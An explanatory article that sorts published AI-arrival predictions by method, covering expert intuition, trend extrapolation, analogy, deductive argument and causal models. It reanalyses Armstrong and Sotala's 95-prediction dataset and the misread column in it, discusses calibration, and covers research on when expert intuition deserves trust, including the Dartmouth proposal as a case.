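# Classifying AI predictions by method: expert intuition, trend extrapolation, analogy and deductive argument

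## What does it mean to sort AI predictions by method?

Sorting AI predictions by method means grouping them by the reasoning behind them, whatever they conclude. People have published predictions about AI since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his conversational test, in which a computer tries to be taken for a person, 30% of the time. Most later predictions that give a date concern human-level AI, a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have called such a machine everything from impossible to just around the corner, and they have reasoned in very different ways. One researcher trusts her feel for the field, while others extend a curve of computer speeds, compare AI with the industrial revolution, or argue from a theorem in logic.

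Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala built the best-known scheme to accompany a database of published predictions, and presented it in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) refined the scheme and applied it to five well-known cases.

Sorting AI predictions by method was meant to help readers decide how far to trust a forecast before its date arrives. Nobody can check a forecast of human-level AI until then, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, found that the field still has no stock of settled forecasts against which to score forecasters. The reasoning behind a forecast is one of the few things readers can examine in the meantime.

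### What counts as a prediction

Armstrong and Sotala count as a prediction anything that constrains our expectation of the future. A statement qualifies if we would expect to see different things depending on whether it was true or false. Dated forecasts qualify, and so do conditional statements (if A happens, B will follow) and flat denials. Their example of a denial is the conservation of energy, since anyone who accepts it stops expecting to see a working perpetual motion machine. Though undated, it rules out more futures than most dated forecasts do. The 2014 paper links this definition to Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability and treats every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction.

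A statement does not pass the test just because it includes a date. One author foresaw an AI "Omega point" in 2040. That date doesn't constrain anything until someone reads the paper closely and works out what would count as an Omega point and, harder, what wouldn't.

What a prediction asserts is its type. Armstrong and Sotala have four, and admit that they overlap:

- Timelines and outcomes attach a date or a result to some milestone. Turing's figure for 2000 is one.
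- Scenarios are conditional. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued in 1994 that a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment.
- Plans are conditional on somebody carrying them out. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008 that one could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
- Issues and metastatements concern an obstacle, or the field as a whole. The physicist David Deutsch held in 2012 that nobody will build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

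A prediction's method is separate from its type. If someone names 2045, we know the type of prediction but not the method, because she may have guessed, extended a curve or run a simulation. One method can also produce several types of prediction. Armstrong and colleagues find that a 1955 research plan and a philosopher's attack on the whole field ten years later both relied on comparing AI with other cases.

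The distinction between a prediction's method and its type matters when ranking methods. The error in a predicted date can be measured in years, but a metastatement can only be judged right, wrong or too vague to assess. If philosophers mostly make metastatements and engineers mostly predict dates, a comparison of their records is partly a comparison of prediction types.

### Six methods, four everyday names

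A causal model, the kind used in physics, predicts an outcome from the factors that drive it. The predictor lists the relevant facts, states how each affects the result, and calculates, so different facts would give a different answer. Outside the hard sciences, people seldom know the causes well enough to do this. They can instead use what Armstrong and Sotala call a non-causal model, in which they measure a pattern and extend it forward without a theory of why it holds. This is commonly called trend extrapolation, and the standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

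Predictors who take the outside view, or argue by analogy in ordinary speech, group AI with other cases and expect it to behave as they did. Both papers use the inventor Ray Kurzweil as their example. He argued that transistor counts, hard drives, network capacity and pixels per dollar had all grown exponentially, and that AI belongs to the same family and so will develop along a similar curve. The argument depends entirely on this grouping, and Armstrong and colleagues complain that predictors rarely justify their groupings beyond general plausibility.

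A philosophical argument derives a claim about AI from general premises, which is roughly what people mean by deduction. Some of these arguments conclude that AI is impossible. The more careful ones identify a problem that someone has to solve before AI can be built, or problems that might follow if it is.

The remaining method is judgement. Many predictions rest on the standing of the person who makes them. The written argument has gaps, and the reader has to trust that the person's years of work in the field have filled them. The 2012 paper calls this expert authority and the 2014 paper calls it expert judgement, but expert intuition is the plainer name. Non-expert judgement is the same kind of prediction from a journalist, a chief executive, or a physicist commenting on AI.

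So the everyday names cover four of the six headings, leaving out causal models and one other. Someone who calculates a date from chip prices, research budgets and the cost of training a system is doing more than using her intuition or extending a trend, because she also has to explain what drives the trend. Her model derives its output from premises, as a deductive argument does, but those premises are quantities that other people can measure and correct, whereas deductive arguments about AI mostly contain no quantities.

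Non-expert judgement is also an awkward category because it describes a person as much as a method. A professor and an amateur who each name a year on a hunch have used the same method. Armstrong and colleagues come close to conceding this when they advise readers to assess an outsider's prediction as though someone else had written it, and suggest the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. The same argument can also fairly be labelled either expert or non-expert. Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos" runs from biological evolution through technology to computing. In their section on methods, Armstrong and colleagues name his expertise as the law's main support. In their case study, they describe the law as backed by non-expert opinion, because he is neither a cosmologist nor an evolutionary biologist.

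Even the four good pairs are a little loose. The scheme counts a list of unsolved problems as a philosophical argument, though such a list isn't a deduction. Kurzweil's analogy includes a trend, since he borrows the shape of the other technologies' curves.

### A prediction with two methods inside it

AI predictions usually combine more than one method. Armstrong and colleagues classified five famous predictions and assigned at least two methods to each, including four to Kurzweil's 1999 book.

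The mixture that causes the most confusion runs: computers will match the brain's speed in year X, so AI arrives then. Armstrong and Sotala give predictions of this kind their own nickname, "Moore's law hence AI". Sarma and colleagues call it the hardware parity argument and associate it with Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain performs about B operations per second.
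2. Computers get faster along a known curve, and they will reach B operations per second in year X.
3. When computers are that fast, human-level AI will exist, or will follow almost at once.
4. Therefore human-level AI arrives in year X.

Premise 2 is a trend extrapolation, and it supplies the date. Premise 1 is a poor estimate from neuroscience. According to Sarma and colleagues, figures for the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one measures and how. If computing power doubles at a steady rate, a thousandfold error in B moves X by about ten doubling periods.

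Premise 3 is different because data on chip speeds can't show the speed at which thinking starts. Someone has to judge that speed is what machines lack, and the prediction then depends on that person's judgement. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues describe an imaginary expert who picks a threshold of computing power and uses Moore's law to work out the year it will be reached. They say the law is a factor in the argument, but the expert's judgement about the threshold is crucial.

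The 2012 paper describes the gap by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind is progress on a problem that hard work and money will solve, which people forecast fairly well, while insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. Premise 3 holds only if all the remaining work is grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that predictors often don't argue that it is. Later models that start from the brain add hardware prices, budgets and better algorithms, but the gap remains. Sarma and colleagues still describe the step from brain-equivalent computing to general intelligence as "assumed rather than demonstrated".

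One could support premise 3 in other ways, each using a different method. A philosopher might deduce that a fast enough computer could imitate the brain, because the brain is a physical system. This shows only that imitation is possible, and leaves open whether anyone will have written the program by year X. Someone else might argue by analogy with chess, where faster machines did play better, and expect the same of intelligence in general. One could also measure how the performance of AI systems rises with the computing power used, and extrapolate that curve as well. This looks like the best of the three to an engineer, but someone must still judge which score on which test counts as human-level AI.

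Suppose year X passes and the chips have arrived on schedule, but there is no human-level AI. The error was in the judgement, since the extrapolation correctly predicted the chips. A scorer who had classified the whole prediction as extrapolation, because the date came from that step, would blame the wrong method. Labelling each step separately and asking which one the conclusion depends on most helps prevent this mistake, though it takes longer and two careful people may still disagree.

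Armstrong and Sotala call their scheme loose and invite readers to adapt it, or to discard it where it doesn't fit. The 2014 paper adds that the purpose is clarity and that nobody should force every prediction into a category. Armstrong and Sotala arrived at the six headings by reading published predictions and noting what they found, so the list may be incomplete and its categories may overlap. Any count of predictions by method has the same limits and depends on how someone labeled each prediction.

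### Older and newer ways of dividing the field

Professional technology forecasters had been sorting their methods for decades. In 1987 Porter and Rossini grouped hundreds of techniques into five families: monitoring, expert opinion, trend extrapolation, modelling and scenarios. Three of these closely match headings in the AI scheme, but scenarios and monitoring don't. Porter and Rossini treat scenarios as a method, while Armstrong and Sotala treat them as a type of prediction. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* points out that monitoring gathers data for a forecast but doesn't produce one by itself.

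The same textbook notes that analogy has no clear place among the five families, and later schemes put it in different ones. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) classifies analogy as extrapolation because both rely on historical data. Porter's *Technology foresight* (2010) presents an expanded version of the scheme, with 13 families and some 48 methods, and puts analogies under "Matrices". Porter calls the assignment of methods to families debatable and recommends treating his table as a shopping list.

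Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla used a simpler classification in their January 2023 literature review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI. They compared ten forecasts of advanced AI, calling a forecast model-based if an explicit model produced it and judgement-based if a person or group made it without one. They then loosely divided the models into inside-view models, which use detailed data on things like computing power and algorithms, and outside-view models, which work from broad base rates.

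| Everyday name | Armstrong and Sotala | Porter and Rossini | National Research Council | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert intuition | Expert judgement | Expert opinion | Judgmental or intuitive | Judgement-based |
| Trend extrapolation | Non-causal model | Trend extrapolation | Extrapolation and trend analysis | Model-based |
| Analogy | Outside view | No clear place | Extrapolation and trend analysis | Model-based, outside view |
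| Deductive argument | Philosophical argument | None | None | None |
| (none) | Causal model | Modelling | Models | Model-based, inside view |
| (none) | A type of prediction | Scenarios | Scenarios and simulations | None |

Deductive argument appears only in the AI scheme, probably because the general schemes list techniques that a planner might commission, and planners don't commission impossibility proofs. Armstrong and Sotala were sorting what people had already written about AI, and a good deal of that was philosophy.

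Sorting predictions into models and judgement is easier than sorting them under six headings, but these two categories also overlap. Epoch AI warns that judgement-based forecasts may use the models as inputs. Ajeya Cotra has a forecast in each category. Her influential 2020 model, which uses biological systems to estimate the computing power needed for advanced AI, counts as model-based, while her personal update of 2022, which she derived from that model, counts as judgement-based. Models also depend on judgement. In the model that predicts when a whole human brain will be simulated, the author chose the probability distributions for the component technologies. The reviewers call these distributions very subjective, and the predicted date is very sensitive to some of them.

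Still, the forecasts did differ by category. The two inside-view models had median dates of 2052 and 2064, all three outside-view models had medians beyond 2100, and the five judgement-based forecasts fell between 2039 and 2060. These numbers are out of date. The median on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, went from 2039 in that review to about 2033 by early 2026. The pattern is still interesting, but it doesn't show that the choice of model drives the forecast, because someone who already expects AI soon may find the inside-view models more convincing. One team of forecasters in the review, Samotsvety, had recently moved to much shorter timelines, and the reviewers attributed much of the change to the team's shift from outside-view models to inside-view ones.

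### The trouble with "outside view"

By 2023, Epoch AI was using "outside view" more broadly than Armstrong and Sotala had. Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the phrase should be abandoned. His essay lists the procedures he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several methods, adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Cotra's model appears both on this list and on his list of things people call the inside view.

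Kokotajlo argues that "the outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, in which a forecaster finds past cases similar to the present one, looks up how often the event occurred among them, and uses that frequency as the probability. The method deliberately ignores the details of the present case. Analogy, as he uses the word, is the same procedure with lower standards, since the cases may be few and only weakly similar. He objects to the wider usage because reference class forecasting has earned a good reputation in research on forecasting, and people use the phrase to give that reputation to procedures that haven't earned it. A person who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset or may just find the idea weird. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the phrase and naming the procedure.

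His evidence is thin. He compiled the lists from what he calls fuzzy memory of many conversations, and he is only guessing that no more than about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. One might also reply that when people misuse a term, we should correct them and keep the term. But published work supports him to some extent. One of Epoch AI's outside-view models counts important discoveries in the field since 1945 and extends a straight line fitted to them. Under the 2012 scheme, this is plain trend extrapolation, a non-causal model, and it involves no comparison with other cases.

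### Looking back at old predictions

Anyone who sorts past predictions and judges how accurate they were has to contend with hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to believe that the outcome was almost inevitable and that those involved should have foreseen it. They also misremember their own wrong judgments as right. Armstrong and colleagues, citing 1975 work by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, conclude that assessors should judge a prediction by the knowledge available when it was made, and should read only what the predictor wrote then, ignoring later clarifications.

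Hindsight bias can affect how people classify predictions as well as how they score them. A confident research proposal that failed reads like a hunch, though the same text would read like expertise if the project had succeeded. The three authors already knew a good deal about the outcomes of most of their five cases when they chose the labels, and knowing about the bias gives only weak protection against it.

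Calibration is one standard for scoring forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibration plot shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, so perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) distinguishes it from resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated. Another says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. She is equally well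 calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful because they show which days are likely to be wet.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.09.

Calibration is easy to misjudge while some questions are still open. A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline, so scoring the forecasts early gives too high a share of yeses. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect on 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 of those events had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of positive outcomes, for given forecasts,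 by 1.47 percentage points.

The distortion goes the other way for dated predictions of human-level AI. Until a machine counts as human-level, we can only score predictions whose dates have passed, and all of those are wrong. This counts against any method whose users favour a short forecast range (the time between making a prediction and the date it refers to), and it leaves methods whose users gave distant dates untested.

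Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts with known outcomes, and human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once, if it arrives at all. Metaculus forecasters have a good record on short, well-specified questions, but Sarma and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event. Until there are outcomes, researchers can compare only how widely the predicted dates scatter and whether experts' dates differ from everyone else's.

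## What happened when 95 dated predictions were coded by method?

Armstrong and Sotala's database records each prediction and the method behind it. They seem to have accidentally compared the dates that different methods produce, because they misread a column of their spreadsheet. Their published comparison of two kinds of people makes more sense as a comparison of predictions that rest on expert authority with predictions that rest on something else.

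### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the online literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) commissioned the work. The collection uses the broad definition of a prediction, so it includes undated claims such as "computers can't think because they don't have bodies". Even on a generous reading, only 95 of the 257 gave a date for human-level AI.

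Leaving out the other 162 probably changed the mix of methods. Armstrong first analysed the data in an August 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, where he noted that people in the early days of computing were very willing to call AI impossible. A claim of impossibility has no date, so it was left out of the 95. Many such claims are philosophical arguments, so the dated set is a poor place to look for that method. Armstrong also found that no dated prediction made before the 1990s put AI more than fifty years away. Some later ones did, and he suspects that "in a century or two" had partly replaced "never".

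Few of the 95 came in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single "median" year. He set out his rules when he released the data, in *AI timeline prediction data* (2012):

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year.
- If the entry pooled the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
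- If the predictor dated only a weaker machine or a superintelligent one, he used that date unadjusted. The list had about as many of one as of the other, and not many of either.

Some phrases still needed a judgement call. "Within forty years" could be read as a range, which puts the median twenty years ahead, in the most crowded part of the data. It could also be read as a deadline, which puts the median forty years ahead, far outside that part.

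The rules may also affect some methods more than others. Extending a curve to a threshold usually produces a year, which needs no interpretation, while a person speaking from intuition is probably more likely to say "in a few decades". Armstrong made all these judgments himself. He invited readers to produce their own medians from a copy of the data that left his out, and advised them to set their criteria before they started.

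### Eight codes and a misread column

Katja Grace worked on the data for AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about when advanced AI might arrive. Her *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) describes eight columns in the spreadsheet that record how each person reached a prediction. Six match the headings of the 2012 scheme: causal model, noncausal model, outside view, philosophical argument, expert authority and non-expert authority. The other two are "restatement", presumably for repeats of existing predictions, and "unclear".

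Armstrong and Sotala reported marking each prediction as "expert" or "non-expert" and comparing the 62 expert predictions with the 33 non-expert ones. Grace found no column in the public spreadsheet that classifies people this way, but she found that 62 predictions are coded "expert authority", which leaves 33 without that code. She concluded that somebody had mistaken a column about the basis of each prediction for one about the person who made it. Sotala suggested the same explanation, and according to Grace, both he and Armstrong agree that the published finding rests on an error.

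Some entries also fit her explanation. Brad Darrach, who wrote about an early robot for *Life* magazine in 1970, is among the 62, while the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel have entries among the 33. This is reasonable if the coding records the method behind each prediction, though it would be bizarre as a list of experts. A journalist can pass on what researchers told him, and a researcher can offer an argument or a model instead of relying on his own authority.

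Grace had to infer the code's meaning from comments and context. She thinks it covers experts who consulted their own intuition and gave no further justification, and non-experts who drew on expert judgements. On that reading, the code is broader than expert intuition, since it would include Darrach's article.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the original reading in their 2014 paper, but the mistake affects only the comparison between the two groups. The best-known result from the database, that people tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, comes from all 95 predictions and doesn't depend on the column. Sarma and colleagues cited this result in 2026 as "moving horizon" bias and warned that the dataset is limited.

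### The published figures as a comparison of methods

With the labels corrected, the two papers contain the following comparison:

| | Rests on expert authority | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | 62 | 33 |
| Date 16 to 25 years ahead | 21 (34%) | 13 (39%) |
| Date beyond 2100 | 3 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of dates, leaving out those beyond 2100 | 26 years | 27 years |

Nobody seems to have published a count for the other seven codes or compared the dates predicted under them. The papers don't show how many of the 33 used a trend, an analogy or a causal model.

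The two groups look alike, but the samples are small enough to hide a large difference. The shares in the 16-to-25-year window differ by 5.5 percentage points. Treating the predictions as independent draws, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 62 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 33) ≈ 0.104,

or about 10 points. A 95% interval extends roughly twice as far in each direction, so it runs from 26 points below the other group to 15 points above it. Predictions resting on expert authority might fall in the window far less often than the rest, or considerably more often, and a sample like this could still have come out as it did.

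The difference in spread isn't decisive either. Excluding dates beyond 2100 leaves 59 predictions in one group and 29 in the other. If the dates were roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of each standard deviation would be the deviation divided by √(2(n − 1)), or 2.4 years for the larger group and 3.6 for the smaller. The one-year difference between the standard deviations therefore has a margin of error of about eight and a half years either way.

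Leaving out the latest dates also removes the part of the data where the groups differ most. Four of the 33 predictions lie beyond 2100, against three of the 62, so such dates are two and a half times as common in the smaller group. Using a different cutoff, *AI timeline predictions* also found that the 33 were relatively more likely to look over 75 years ahead. This might be a real effect of method, but there are very few cases. If the seven dates beyond 2100 were distributed at random among the 95 predictions, four or more would fall in the group of 33 nearly a fifth of the time.

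Armstrong also chose the window after seeing the data. In his blog post, he checked the stereotype that new technology is always 20 to 30 years away, found that the histogram didn't quite fit it, and observed that 15 to 25 years would fit better. This is a sensible way to describe a peak but a weaker basis for comparing two groups, because a window picked for holding many of the pooled predictions shows little about how the groups differ outside it.

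### Mixed groups

Grace thinks it would be hard to draw useful conclusions even from the corrected comparison, because each group is a mixture and the division between them is "pretty random". The group of 62 predictions combines those of experts who gave no reasons with those of non-experts who listened to experts. The group of 33 combines those of experts who gave reasons with those of most of the non-experts, plus restatements and unclear cases.

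One of the 33 is Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert prediction, and by 2012 he no longer stood by the date. The 2012 paper cites a 2007 manuscript of his as an example of a prediction based simply on the predictor's feelings. If this is the same prediction, the group that supposedly contains the models and arguments also contains at least one hunch. It probably contains others, since "non-expert authority" is one of the codes included in that group.

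Combining predictions made by different methods can also hide differences between the methods. Suppose causal models gave dates ten years earlier than expert intuition, and analogies gave dates ten years later. A group with equal numbers of each would have about the same average date as expert intuition, and a reader would conclude that method made no difference.

It is also unclear how mixed the 62 are. In a 2012 discussion thread titled *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, someone who had worked with the data remembered many non-experts basing their predictions on what experts were saying. The person replying remembered it differently, and had earlier said that predictors very rarely quote one another and that many predictions look like individual guesses. Another participant objected that people absorb ideas from background reading without citing it. If so, a prediction coded as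 an independent judgement may draw a good deal on someone else's.

Some people also appear in both groups. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the statistician I. J. Good each have at least one prediction coded as expert authority and at least one that isn't. Grace estimates that these repeated entries make up a little over 10% of the data, so they can't fully explain why the groups are similar. But the predictions aren't independent because of them, so the intervals calculated above are, if anything, too narrow.

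Her more damaging inference from the repeats is that whether a person gives reasons on a particular occasion may be close to chance. Kurzweil's date probably doesn't depend much on whether he mentions hardware trends that day. An interviewer with little space might print the year and cut the explanation, and the spreadsheet would then record two methods for one line of thought. Any coding of predictions from published text has this limit, because a coder can record only the published reasoning, which may differ from the reasoning that produced the date.

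Comparing the dates each person predicted with and without stated reasons would partly avoid this problem, because differences between people could not be mistaken for differences between methods. But only five people made both kinds of prediction, and years separate some of their predictions, so the comparison wouldn't settle much.

### AI Impacts' revision

Apart from the misread column, there were problems with the entries. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, by AI Impacts, describes a revised version with 65 predictions instead of 95. The editors removed duplicates from different sources and predictions made within ten years of another by the same person. They also removed several large surveys, each of which had counted as a single prediction, because a survey median differs from one person's public statement. Other entries were removed because they didn't seem to concern general AI or had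 apparently been collected in a biased way. The editors also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed.

After the dataset lost almost a third of its entries, the median of Armstrong's estimates stayed at 2030. The mean rose from 2040 to 2046, mostly because it is sensitive to a few extreme dates.

Interpreting the statements differently had more effect. AI Impacts objected that the midpoint rule could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though speakers probably mean much the same by both. It instead recorded up to two dates for each statement: the earliest year at which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not, and the latest at which it implies that AI is less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second. The median is 2037 for the first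 date and 2033 for the second.

AI Impacts acknowledges that this approach has its own distortions. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as thinking it more likely than not from 3000 onward, though she may expect it within decades. Still, the two readings of nearly the same material give typical dates three to seven years apart, which makes the one-year gap between the spreads of the two method groups look even less meaningful.

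AI Impacts kept the method codes in its version but did not recheck Armstrong and Sotala's findings on the smaller set. It explained that those findings were mostly qualitative, so if someone new disagreed about whether two graphs look alike, the cause might be the change of judge rather than the change in data. Grace also wrote that her team lacked time to repeat the comparison with people properly classified.

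In the revised set, all six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median distance. If each had an even chance of falling above or below the median, all six would fall below it 1.6% of the time. A method that was popular in the 1960s would therefore look optimistic even if the optimism came from the decade rather than the method, so a fair comparison of the codes would also have to match predictions by year.

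### Similar dates and unknown accuracy

Even if the two groups produced the same pattern of dates, that wouldn't show that expert authority is as accurate as the alternatives. The histograms count years from the moment of prediction, so "twenty years from now" falls in the same bar whether someone wrote it in 1960 or 2010, though the first prediction had failed by 1980 and the second pointed to 2030. Equal standard deviations wouldn't show equal accuracy either, because one group's predictions could centre on 2030 and another's on 2070 with the same spread.

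The predictions may not concern the same event. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts compares how two AI researchers understood a question about machines roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took such a machine to be one that processes information on roughly human principles, even if its abilities differ from ours. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. If forecasters using different methods tend to use different definitions, the definitions could explain either differences or similarities in their dates.

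Selection could also make the methods look alike. AI Impacts found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by roughly comparable people, as we would expect if people with exciting views are more eager to publish them. Every prediction in the database passed through some filter of this kind. If a date five years away seems too rash to publish and one two centuries away too dull, published dates will cluster in between, whatever method produced them.

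By 2012, the predicted dates had passed for only 15 of the 95 predictions. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions had been made about as far ahead of their dates as the others, and suggested that newer predictions might share their errors. AI Impacts considers the similarity between old and new predictions only weak evidence that the new ones are unreliable. This comparison treats all the predictions together, so it gives no reason to prefer one method to another.

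Neither paper divides the 15 failures by method. If they split in the same proportion as the whole set, about ten rested on expert authority and five on something else, and both groups would have a success rate of zero. The sizes of the errors can't show which group did better, because only a minimum is known for each. In 2012, for example, a forecast of AI by 1980 was wrong by at least 32 years.

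## When can an expert's intuition about AI be trusted?

The database can't show whether expert intuition works better than the alternatives. Psychologists have found expert intuition easier to test in other fields, where experts repeatedly make the same kind of judgement and soon learn how it turned out. Armstrong and colleagues use the psychologists' findings to estimate how well experts should be able to predict when human-level AI will arrive, before anyone can check the predictions.

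### Good judgement depends on the task

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions whose experts judge well, such as livestock judges and chess masters, with others whose experts judge badly, such as stockbrokers and parole officers. He concluded that the difference came mostly from the task, and listed ten features that separate the two groups. The last column of the table below applies each feature to predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

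| Feature | Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material they judge | Stays the same | Keeps changing | Bad: techniques change every few years |
| Subject | Things | Behaviour | Mixed: a machine is a thing, but its date depends on researchers and funders |
| Agreement on the material | Experts agree | Experts disagree | Bad: they disagree about what counts as human-level |
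| Predictability | Higher | Lower | Bad, if the work still needs new ideas |
| Errors | People expect some | People expect few | Good |
| Repetition | Repetitive task | Unique task | Bad: the event happens once |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable | Bad: it comes decades late |
| Analysis | Objective | Subjective only | Mixed: tests measure some abilities |
| Structure | Splits into parts | Doesn't split | Depends on the expert's approach |
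| Decision aids | Common | Rare | Bad in 2014, better since |

Armstrong and colleagues find only one feature that clearly favours expert intuition about AI dates, which is that everybody expects the dates to be wrong. They consider the lack of feedback the most serious problem. An expert can make the task better suited to intuition by splitting it into parts, but she can't make the event repeat.

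Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in 2009, although Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough that what the expert notices reliably indicates what will happen next, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure in a field with no reliable patterns to learn.

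A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan worked, but a researcher who predicts in 1965 that human-level AI will arrive by 1985 waits twenty years to find out. At that rate, she gets feedback only twice in a forty-year career. The feedback also tells her little. In 1985 she learns that her prediction was wrong, but not whether human-level AI is five years away or a hundred, or which of her impressions misled her.

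Neither account quantifies how poor expert judgment is likely to be. AI Impacts accepted in 2015 that AI shares several features with fields where experts do poorly, but noted that it hadn't looked into how much those features affect accuracy. The features in the table aren't weighted, so someone could agree with every entry and still not know whether to expect errors of five years or fifty.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, that compared professionals' predictions with those of a mechanical rule, such as a formula that adds up weighted test scores. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly more accurate than the professionals in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly less accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well, which still favors the rule because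 it takes almost no time or money to apply.

Armstrong and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that experts design a simple model and let it make the prediction. The evidence only partly applies to AI. A hospital can check its formula against hundreds of patients whose outcomes it knows, but a formula for predicting human-level AI can't be checked this way because there are no past cases. Grove's results are a better reason to prefer rules for questions such as next year's test scores, where past data are available.

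### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 four researchers proposed a "2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College for the following summer. The project gave the field its name. The researchers conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find ways to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these if the right people worked together for a summer.

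John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon were probably as well placed to judge as anyone. McCarthy had worked on the mathematics of thought, Minsky had worked extensively with neural networks, Rochester had designed the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer, and Shannon had founded information theory. They knew from experience what computers could and couldn't do. Armstrong and colleagues also find the full proposal careful. It divides the problem into parts, treats searching through every possibility as inefficient, discusses how machines might cope with random errors, and cites earlier successes.

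In the proposal, the four researchers don't explain why they were so confident, so Armstrong and colleagues reconstruct the reasons, and admit that this is partly subjective. The four had repeatedly taken a complicated problem, built a simple model of it and then improved the model. Intelligence looked like another problem of this kind, so their forecast was partly an analogy with their own earlier work. They also had no reason to doubt the ordinary human sense of what is difficult. Computers were already doing calculations that required highly skilled people, so parsing an English sentence, which any child can do, seemed unlikely to be harder. Researchers had not yet noticed what they now call Moravec's paradox, that the tasks people find easy are often the most difficult for machines.

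A third assumption was that the brain wastes most of its processing. Anyone who expected a machine like the IBM 701 to think was assuming this, because the machine had only 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues say the assumption was neither obviously right nor obviously wrong at the time.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that an impartial reader in 1955 would have had good reason to believe the Dartmouth proposal, and that it needed only more humility about which parts might prove hard. Logic and information theory were advancing quickly, and nobody had solid grounds for calling the tasks impossible. A sceptic could have replied that the formal models had solved the easiest problems first, and that philosophers had long pointed out how complex the mind is. Both views were plausible, and the sceptic's turned out to be right. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues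 wrote that nobody had yet completed any of the tasks. Some seventy years after the proposal, machines converse fluently and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

The proposal arguably promised less than this verdict implies, since a "significant advance" on one problem out of several is a modest goal, and the document doesn't say what would count as one. But even if the organisers badly underestimated the difficulty, their case fits quite well with Kahneman and Klein's account, in which a professional may have real skill in one part of a job and none in another without feeling the difference. The Dartmouth group had years of quick feedback about programming computers, but nobody had any about how long it takes to build a mind. Their programming experience probably made them feel qualified to judge that too.

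### Simon, Good and Minsky

Other pioneers put dates on their forecasts. Working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these forecasts to their original sources. He found that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real, though later writers have often exaggerated it.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Many early researchers also mistakenly thought that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding intelligence in general.

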